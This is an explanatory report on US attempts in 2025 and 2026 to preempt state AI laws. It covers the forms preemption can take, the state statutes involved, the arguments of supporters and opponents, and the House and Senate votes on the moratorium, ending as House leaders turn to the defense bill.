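# Why Blocking State AI Laws Drew Opposition From Both Parties in the United States

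## What is AI preemption, and why did its supporters want it?

AI preemption means using federal law to override state laws on artificial intelligence. The question arose because Congress had done little to regulate AI. As of June 2025, no federal statute gave any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). State legislatures had passed more than a hundred AI laws in 2024 alone.

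Starting in May 2025, President Trump, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry tried several times to block or limit state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed these attempts, as did many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators, along with child-safety groups and populist conservatives (Republicans and allied groups who distrust large technology companies and want government to restrain them). By the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals.

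### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," so a valid federal statute overrides a state statute that conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains that preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating some subject. It is implied when the statute contains no such ban but a court concludes that Congress meant to displace state law anyway. A court may reach that conclusion because federal rules already cover the whole field, as they do in nuclear safety, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

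Congress can also include savings clauses, which list kinds of state law that survive. In the AI debate, a surviving category is usually called a carve-out, and the usual example is child safety. When the wording is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not intend to displace the states' traditional power to protect health and safety. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently and appeared to drop it for express preemption in 2016, so neither side in the AI dispute can count on it.

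Preemption requires a federal law. A president cannot preempt state laws by order, and an agency can do so only with power that Congress has given it. As the White House was preparing an executive order on state AI laws, S&P Global (2025) quoted Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge as saying, "The President has no authority or power to overrule them by decree."

### One chatbot law under four federal schemes

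Proposals to override state AI laws have taken four forms, which a hypothetical law can illustrate. Suppose a state regulates companies that offer AI chatbots to children. They must remind users under 18 once an hour that they are not talking to a person, and they must get a parent's consent before opening a child's account.

A moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years. The House of Representatives passed one in May 2025 as part of a reconciliation bill (a budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority). Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, are two of the idea's most active defenders. Their *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) describes how the House version would have worked. For ten years, no state or city could have enforced a law that specifically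 targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any process derived from statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

Both duties in the invented law apply only to AI chatbots, so both would go unenforced into the mid-2030s, with no federal rule in their place. The House text exempted laws that treat AI the same as comparable non-AI systems, so legislators could save the consent rule by extending it to every online service that chats with children, including services staffed by people. They could not extend the hourly reminder in the same way, because it makes no sense when the child is chatting with a person.

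A condition on federal grants would leave a state's law in place but make the state give up money if it enforced that law. Senate Republicans took this route in June 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* explains that their text made the same ten-year pause a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend internet service. According to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, the Senate bill called this a "temporary pause." The state in the example could keep enforcing its chatbot law and forgo the money, or take the money and stop enforcing the law. A poor rural state would be under far more pressure to take the money than a rich urban one. This is not strictly preemption, since the state decides, but both supporters and opponents treated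 it as a way to achieve the same end. Industry also defended the link with broadband. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of a technology trade association, claimed that AI could save broadband builders 5 to 10 percent of their capital costs if they could use it uniformly across their networks.

A federal ceiling replaces the state's rule with a national one that no state may exceed. For example, Congress could require chatbot companies to show children one notice at the start of each conversation and forbid states to require more. The hourly reminder and the consent rule would no longer apply, but children in a state that had no chatbot law would gain a notice.

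The main real example is the FRONTIER Act, which three House members from each party sponsored in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would create federal duties on catastrophic risk and bar states from adding new ones on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in force general laws, laws on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors. The invented chatbot law would therefore probably survive.

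A federal floor makes the same national notice a minimum. The hourly reminder and the consent rule stay in force because they go further, while a state with a weaker rule must meet the federal one. Environmental law has long worked this way. According to ChangeLab Solutions, the Clean Water Act displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one and permits stricter ones. In November 2026 Representative Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, called for "floor preemption" in a new summary of the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

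Even under a federal floor, judges have to decide which rule is more protective. Parental consent, for example, may shield a child from a manipulative chatbot but also require the family to hand over identity documents. Congress can also add a sunset (Duke University, 2022), a date on which a provision repeals itself, to any of the four forms of preemption. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, paired a three-year override of state law with federal rules for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

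### The state laws at stake

The real laws are a mixed lot, and Republican states wrote many of them.

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) protects a person's voice, along with name and likeness, as property, and lets people sue over unauthorized imitations, including ones made with AI.
- Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) confirms that existing antidiscrimination law covers AI, prohibits the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights, and requires state agencies to disclose their use of AI.
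- Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) requires disclosure when people deal with generative AI in certain settings, and lets companies apply for temporary relief from some rules while they test products.
- Colorado's AI Act (2024) would have made developers and users of AI in housing, employment, health care and education document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care against discrimination. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law built on notices.
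- California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

The Texas and Colorado descriptions come from Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Utah has kept adding to its law, passing bills in 2026 that stop health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input and prohibit platforms from distributing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the 2025 moratorium would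 have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The total would have depended on how courts read "regulating," which the House text did not define.

### Federal attempts, May 2025 to November 2026

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the reconciliation bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but finds in the debate a persistent pressure to centralize authority, and later events support that finding. Within five months, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defense bill to pass preemption, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The White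 House then acted alone. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), its December 2025 order gave several agencies until March 11, 2026 to take steps against state laws, and only the Justice Department met the deadline. The June 2026 draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), was the first with a Democratic co-author.

| Date | Federal attempt | Form | Source |
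|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–14, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Committee approves a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws | Moratorium | Cantwell; Frazier and Thierer |
| May 22, 2025 | House passes the reconciliation bill containing the bar | Moratorium | Frazier and Thierer |
| June 5, 2025 | Senate text ties a ten-year pause to BEAD money | Grant condition | Cantwell |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate strikes the provision, by then down to five years | Grant condition | Bloomberg Law |
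| November 17–18, 2025 | House leaders weigh using the defense bill; Trump backs them | Undecided | Alvarez |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 threatens lawsuits and the loss of some BEAD funds | Lawsuits and grant condition | Broadband Breakfast |
| January 9, 2026 | Justice Department forms its AI Litigation Task Force | Lawsuits | Washington Legal Foundation |
| March 20, 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Request for one national standard | Broadband Breakfast |
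| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act draft limits state laws on AI development for three years | Time-limited ceiling | Roll Call |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's | Implied preemption | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 23, 2026 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act | Ceiling in three areas | LegiScan |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan's new summary calls for letting stricter state laws stand | Floor | Broadband Breakfast |

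### The supporters' case: compliance costs and small firms

On January 28, 2026, leaders of 43 organizations argued for preemption in a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, headed the list of signers, which also included Thierer, free-market think tanks from about a dozen states, and trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. They asked for less than the House had passed in 2025, seeking "targeted" and temporary preemption of certain AI-specific state laws while Congress wrote a national framework, with existing laws still in force.

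Most versions of the argument start with compliance costs. Companies that sell nationwide must track each state's rules, the signers argued, and they pass the expense on to customers through higher prices and fewer choices. Supporters call these differing rules a patchwork. In the worst case, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, a firm with staff in two states with conflicting rules may have no single AI tool it can lawfully use for all of them. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reports 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enacted laws.

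Those totals reveal little about how much state laws conflict, though. Only about one bill in nine became law. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws the year before, in 2024. Twenty-two states barred AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and a company can obey all of those bans without much difficulty. Seventeen states restricted or required disclosure of AI in political advertising, sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research.

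In September 2025 they concluded that the feared chaos had not occurred. Supporters have had more examples to cite since then, because California and New York now regulate frontier developers directly. But the two laws impose largely the same requirements, and the contradictory duties that supporters warn about are still mostly a forecast.

The argument about small firms seems stronger. A large company can absorb legal costs that would put a new one out of business, so state rules could protect the large companies that legislators mean to restrain. Frazier and Thierer write in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a simple change to a privacy policy can cost an ordinary startup more than $6,000 in legal fees. They also cite a forecast that Colorado's 2024 act would lead to the loss of more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output in the technology sector alone.

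Exempting small firms is a simpler remedy for this than displacing state law. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach with spending thresholds, which a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican lead, presents as a way to let smaller innovators build new technology. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) also counts small and mid-sized businesses among those a moratorium could severely disadvantage.

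Colorado's AI act is the supporters' best example of an overbroad law, but it has become an awkward one because the state corrected it without Congress. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in 2024 while warning of "a complex compliance regime." Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Supporters can fairly answer that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued by then, so Colorado did not act entirely freely. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite threw out "many important safety and testing requirements."

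### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, as Congress considered the defense bill, CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The estimate is the sum of two calculations.

The smaller one concerns federal contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's own research found that workers with AI tools are 15 percent more productive. CCIA reasoned that if uniform rules raised adoption among contractors by 20 percent, productivity would rise by 3 percent (a fifth of 15), and competition would pass the gain to the government as $39 billion in lower prices over the decade.

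The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. Federal revenue is usually 17.3 percent of output, so the Treasury would collect an extra $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the whole period.

CCIA's estimate is flawed because it credits preemption with everything Penn Wharton expected AI to add to the economy. Its projection without preemption includes no gain from AI, as though state laws would cancel AI's effect on output for a decade. CCIA argues that without preemption, adoption would slow so much that most of the benefit would fall outside the ten-year window. It offers no evidence for a slowdown that large, and it assumes a much smaller effect in its own procurement calculation. Applying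 the 20 percent from that calculation to the tax side would reduce $561 billion to roughly $100 billion.

*A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025), which Wagener wrote six months earlier, estimated a total of $269 billion. It assumed a 25 percent productivity gain and used a Goldman Sachs growth forecast. Between May and November, the procurement saving fell from $65 billion to $39 billion and the tax figure nearly tripled, even though the policy stayed much the same. Uniform rules may well save the government some money, but these papers do not establish how much. The January 2026 letter omits the figure, although a CCIA vice president signed it.

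### China, large states and the national market

Supporters, including the White House, have argued that the United States cannot beat China while its companies answer to fifty legislatures. The January letter puts national security ahead of consumer prices. Yet its signers cite no project that state law has delayed or moved abroad, and investment in 2025 suggests that state laws were not holding the industry back. Frazier and Thierer themselves credit private investment in AI infrastructure with an estimated 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of that year, while states were passing AI laws.

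National security is a reason for federal rules on the development of powerful models. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the federal government is much better placed than any state to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it has the security agencies, the classified knowledge and the means to attract technical staff. But this argument gives little reason to stop Utah from requiring health insurers to involve a doctor.

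Supporters' complaint about large states is partly about democracy. They argue that companies building one product for the whole country will follow the rules of the strictest large state, so voters in Ohio will live under rules made in California. Frazier and Thierer write that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York seem to think they may "impose their will on the rest of the country," and note that those four states account for almost a quarter of the AI bills under consideration.

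The same four states have about 23 percent of the population, so their share of the bills is roughly in line with their size. But they passed only 12 of the 131 laws in CCIA's state-by-state count, which runs to July 2025. Texas also passed 12, and Utah and North Dakota passed 10 each. The count makes the case against preemption look slightly stronger than it is, because governors in California and New York sign many bills later in the year, and because it gives a law on deepfakes the same weight as one on model safety. Even so, it shows that a ban on state AI laws would have heavily affected Republican legislatures.

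Congress has overridden a single outlier state before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Within a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that displaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from that episode: the state's rule must be out of line, flawed in substance, and likely to become the national rule in practice. The original Colorado act arguably met the first two. It failed the third, since Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas cut its own version down before passing it. California's SB 53 comes closer to being a national rule in practice, because the companies it covers sell the same models everywhere. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether it is flawed in substance.

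### Interstate commerce and the record of earlier technologies

Supporters also make a constitutional argument. AI services cross state lines, and Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Frazier and Thierer add that Congress has used this power often. It barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1994. They rely most on examples from the 1990s, when Congress stopped states from blocking entry into telecommunications and from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. In those cases, they write, Congress did not replace the state rules with a new regime, and the internet flourished.

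Few opponents deny that Congress has the power. They dispute whether it should use it to clear away state rules and put nothing in their place, and here Fu and Phillips-Robins read the history differently. In their account Congress has typically supplied a federal rule whenever it displaced state law on a new technology:

- It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, and gave the new agency exclusive control of the airspace.
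- Food manufacturers asked for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. They got tough federal rules, which states could enforce but not alter.
- Carmakers resisted national emissions limits while only California had them, and came round once New York and Pennsylvania began drafting their own. Congress overrode the states in 1967 and let California seek a waiver, so the industry learned to live with two standards.
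- For drugs and nuclear power, where safety reviews demand more scientists than a state can hire, Congress built up national regulators.

The examples from the 1990s are the best evidence against this pattern, but they are narrow, and none resembles a ten-year bar on state laws about a general-purpose technology that has no federal regulator. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in charge of the industry. The Internet Tax Freedom Act dealt with taxes and left states free to police fraud or privacy online. Airline deregulation kept federal safety rules.

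The Constitution may also limit preemption. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 sports-betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. A valid preemption law must regulate private actors, and Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress has to create a federal scheme along with the ban. Supporters can point out that the same opinion upheld the reasoning behind the airline law because that law gave carriers a right to operate free of state control. No court has tested an AI moratorium against either reading.

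Supporters deny that a moratorium would have left AI unregulated. Frazier and Thierer point out that state consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-liability laws already apply to AI, and they quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books." They are right, and opponents who spoke of lawless AI overstated their case, but general laws have gaps. Courts normally find discrimination only after it has happened, and they usually hold the employer or landlord responsible because the software supplier is harder to sue. Colorado wrote its original act to put duties on the supplier in advance. Supporters of the moratorium call such duties needless, but people who expect harm from AI to be hard to trace or reverse have reason to want them.

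The supporters' case is strongest for the development of large models. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that this is a national market with great economies of scale, where one set of rules is probably better than several, and they suggest that Congress start there with transparency requirements. Past overrides of state law succeeded when advocates of regulation made a deal with an industry that feared many state rules more than one federal rule, usually after state laws had begun to multiply but before they became entrenched. The 2025 moratorium offered advocates of regulation nothing to bargain for. Such a deal is also risky for the industry. The Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both gave companies uniform rules, and critics have blamed both for slowing new products far more than safety required.

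## How did Congress vote on blocking state AI laws in 2025?

In 2025, Congress held only one recorded floor vote on the moratorium by itself, in which the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The House voted on it as one subsection of a 1,037-page tax and spending bill. When House leaders tried to put a similar ban in the defense bill that autumn, neither chamber voted on it. The votes are therefore uneven evidence of members' views, and the 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

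### The committee vote

Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024 that would have limited new federal mandates on AI as well as state laws, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025. He asked executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave whether they would support a ten-year learning period for the states or some other form of federal preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me." The other executives agreed.

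On Sunday, May 11, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of the reconciliation bill. One section dealt with modernizing federal computer systems by buying commercial AI, and the moratorium was one of its subsections.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee met on May 13 and worked through the night. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, moved to delete the ban, calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech," according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Members rejected his amendment 24 to 29 and approved the part of the bill containing the ban 29 to 24, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

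This was the only time in 2025 that House members voted on the moratorium by itself. The Republicans on the committee heard the objections and kept it, so they should count as deliberate supporters. Even so, they described it as a stopgap. Representative Jay Obernolte told the committee, "No one wants this to go on for ten years," and said Congress needed to "get its act together" and write a national framework. Guthrie also spoke of a single national standard. Hendrix reports that Governor Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, also supported the moratorium but would have preferred that it last two to four years.

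### Passage by one vote

Before the bill reached the floor, Republicans changed the clause to cover state laws on AI "entered into interstate commerce" and to exempt laws that impose criminal penalties. Committee staff added the exemption with child sexual abuse material in mind, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed, but the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider, turned her down. The full House therefore never voted on the moratorium separately.

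The House passed the whole bill early on May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. All 215 votes in favor came from Republicans (House Republican Cloakroom, 2025), and all 212 Democrats who voted were against. The two Republicans who voted no, Warren Davidson of Ohio and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, objected to the deficit. Andy Harris of Maryland, chairman of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, voted present and said he wanted to move the bill along despite its shortcomings on spending. None of the three gave AI as a reason for his vote.

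The House passed the bill 215 to 214, so it would have failed if one supporter had switched sides or abstained, since a tied bill fails in the House. Two more Republicans missed the vote by accident, one of them because he had fallen asleep, and Speaker Mike Johnson said the result should have been 217 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025). With both men present, opponents would have needed two supporters to switch sides.

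A Republican who objected to the moratorium probably would not have had to defeat the whole bill to get it removed. Leaders were bargaining for individual votes up to the last evening, mostly over taxes, spending and energy, and they would have given up very little by dropping a clause on state AI laws.

### The members who had not known

On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing that the moratorium was in it. "Full transparency, I did not know about this section," she wrote, adding that she would have voted no. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports her statement along with one by Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska, but Flood's regret was about a different clause, which limited judges' power to hold people in contempt. Greene also told leaders that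 she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site.

House leaders finished the final text at 10:40 p.m., only about eight hours before the vote. But Guthrie had published the moratorium eleven days earlier, and Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he had raised it during the debate, so Greene could have known about it. It seems more likely that she and others were not looking for it, because Republicans were fighting over other parts of the bill.

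Guthrie later partly conceded the point. "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've," he said, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. His allies had persuaded the leadership and the White House but had not approached most Republican members.

The Freedom Caucus's opposition mattered more than Greene's. Nearly all its members had voted for the bill, but in June, members of the caucus signed a letter asking for the moratorium's removal, according to Axios (2025). When asked on June 4 whether he would remove the provision for Greene, Johnson said no and defended it as vital to national security, according to Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

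On the morning of May 22, the House had 220 Republicans and 212 Democrats, including absentees. If all the Democrats had opposed the moratorium in a separate vote, four Republican defectors would have defeated it by producing a 216 to 216 tie. Greene and the Freedom Caucus could probably have provided those four votes. That day, 215 members voted for the tax bill, but it is doubtful that a majority of the House ever wanted the moratorium.

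### The Byrd Rule and the broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium faced the Byrd Rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Such a bill can pass without the 60 votes that most major bills need to overcome a filibuster, but it cannot include provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their policy goals. According to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, any senator may object to a provision, the presiding officer rules on the objection (in practice by following the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official), and overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed seven Democrats.

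A ban on enforcing state laws does not spend or raise money. House drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, which would explain why they put the ban in a section about government computers. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, thought they were preparing to argue that differing state laws would slow the government's purchases of AI. Obernolte made much the same argument in committee. Cruz told NOTUS that opponents would surely challenge the moratorium under the rule and that it might not survive.

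He solved this by rewriting the ban as a condition on the BEAD broadband grants, which made it a spending provision. The bill added $500 million to the program's existing $42.45 billion, and Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits the link to the grants with persuading the parliamentarian, who cleared the text over the weekend of June 21. According to Axios (2025), the new text also set aside $25 million for bulk purchasing agreements, which helped by giving the Congressional Budget Office a budget effect to measure.

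Cruz said a state that kept its AI laws would lose only its share of the new $500 million, but Democrats said it would lose its share of the whole $42.45 billion. Two legal researchers, Arnold and Bullock (2025), analyzed the wording on June 26 and concluded that a court would most likely adopt the Democrats' reading. The parliamentarian reopened her review that week and asked for a rewrite. On June 27 she ruled that the condition could stay as long as it applied only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

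If Cruz was right about the wording, the ruling cut the money at stake from $42.45 billion to $500 million, or from about $850 million to $10 million per state if divided evenly. California could then keep every AI law it had by turning down a grant worth a tiny fraction of its budget. The provision had been an outright ban in May, but by Cruz's account it was now a modest incentive.

Democrats did not accept that account. As late as June 30, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that his latest amendment could still put all the broadband money at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The text partly supported her argument, because it let the federal government take back "grant funds" from any state that accepted some of the new money and then broke the pause, without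 clearly limiting the penalty to that money. A cautious governor could have read that as a threat to the state's existing grants.

Some Republican senators shared the worry about broadband. Others thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

The Republican whom Cruz most needed was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act and state laws on children's safety. On June 24 she said she was willing to work with him as long as states could protect their citizens until a national standard existed. The following weekend they reached a deal. Its full text, amendment 2602, is in the Congressional Record (2025), and it changed the moratorium in three ways:

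- The pause would last five years instead of ten.
- It would bind only states that took some of the new $500 million.
- It would spare "generally applicable" laws, and it gave examples: unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights in a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

The exemption covered a law only if it could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The invented chatbot law from the previous section, which requires an hourly reminder to children, concerns online child safety, which the amendment named. But it covers only AI chatbots, so a company could argue that it is not generally applicable. The company could also argue that an hourly interruption is a disproportionate burden, and the state might have to win both arguments in court before it could safely enforce the law. The ELVIS Act protects voices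 from imitation of any kind, so it would have had a stronger claim to being generally applicable, but it would also have had to meet the burden test.

Critics noticed this problem within hours. EPIC (2025) argued that states might still be unable to enforce the laws Blackburn had set out to protect. Cantwell went further and said the amendment did "nothing to protect kids or consumers," according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. A letter from 130 organizations made the same complaint about the burden test. IAPP reports that Blackburn abandoned the deal when Cruz refused to remove the burden language. On the evening of June 30, she joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

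Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed "easily" and that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement the night before. Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, but one of his opponents, Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, gave a similar account. Steyer said that only hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked like it might survive, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

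With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed, Cruz could lose only three Republicans and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri already opposed the moratorium and Blackburn now did too, so Cruz could lose only one more. Her change of mind was probably decisive, partly because other Republicans with doubts about the moratorium could no longer cite her approval as a reason to accept it.

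### The vote of July 1

The Senate took up the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m., during an all-night series of votes on amendments. Cruz called up the compromise, blamed its collapse on opponents including China and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, and withdrew it. Brown and O'Brien point out that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. Cruz then suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." A voice vote would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, and the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1.

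The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded the result at 4:24 a.m. and listed Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted to keep the provision. He voted against the entire bill less than eight hours later. This makes his earlier vote hard to interpret, because a senator who wanted the bill to fail had little reason to help improve it.

Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, senators struck the ten-year text. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) and the employment law firm Fisher Phillips describe the provision as already down to five years, but the Senate never adopted the five-year version or voted on it. A senator who liked the compromise could still vote to strip the provision, because the only alternative was a longer pause with weaker protection for children and artists.

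Several of the 99 senators who voted to strip the measure blocking state AI laws from the bill had publicly supported blocking such laws in some form. Majority Leader John Thune had predicted that "some version of it" would stay in the bill, according to the business-news site PYMNTS.

| Republican senator | Earlier position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Texas | Led the effort; called the moratorium "a terrific policy" | NOTUS |
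| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | Supported it; liked local control but thought it unworkable for AI | NOTUS |
| Bernie Moreno, Ohio | Supported it; suggested a separate bill if it failed | NOTUS |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Favored a shorter pause, to the end of Trump's term | IAPP |
| John Thune, South Dakota | Expected some version to survive | PYMNTS |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Opposed it; hoped to "kill it in the Senate" | NOTUS |

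Supporters of the provision gave up because by 4 a.m. they had lost. Cantwell had the Democrats' votes, Blackburn had dropped her support, and the sponsor himself was asking the Senate to delete it. A vote to keep it would have changed nothing, and it would have put a senator on record against a majority of Republican governors and against parents who blamed online harms for their children's deaths. Republican leaders also wanted the bill on Trump's desk by July 4 and could barely find the votes for it, and a quick, lopsided vote to delete the provision removed a distraction. The bill passed 51 to 50 at noon, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

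The parties were still divided on other issues. Thirteen minutes after that vote, the Senate rejected a Democratic amendment on wind and solar tax credits 47 to 53, on party lines.

The 99-1 vote is limited evidence of what senators thought of the moratorium. Cruz would not have conceded if he had thought he could win, so a majority of senators must have opposed the ten-year text, probably all 47 in the Democratic caucus and at least four Republicans. The other 49 or so Republicans ranged from quiet opponents to sponsors of the idea. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and says the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Despite that backing, only one senator voted to keep it, so support among Republican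 senators was broad but weak.

The two senators who sponsored the amendment were not against federal preemption as such. Blackburn said states must be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Cantwell said after the vote that it would allow senators to work on a new federal framework for AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Both were rejecting an override that put nothing in place of state law. The roll call does not show how many of the 99 would have voted against an override that came with federal rules.

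The House voted 218 to 214 on July 3 to accept the Senate's version of the bill, which did not include the moratorium, and Trump signed it the next day. House leaders who had called the provision vital a month earlier did not delay the bill to restore it.

### The defense bill

But they had not given up on the idea. On November 17, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the plan in a post the next evening, demanding "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to put it in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill."

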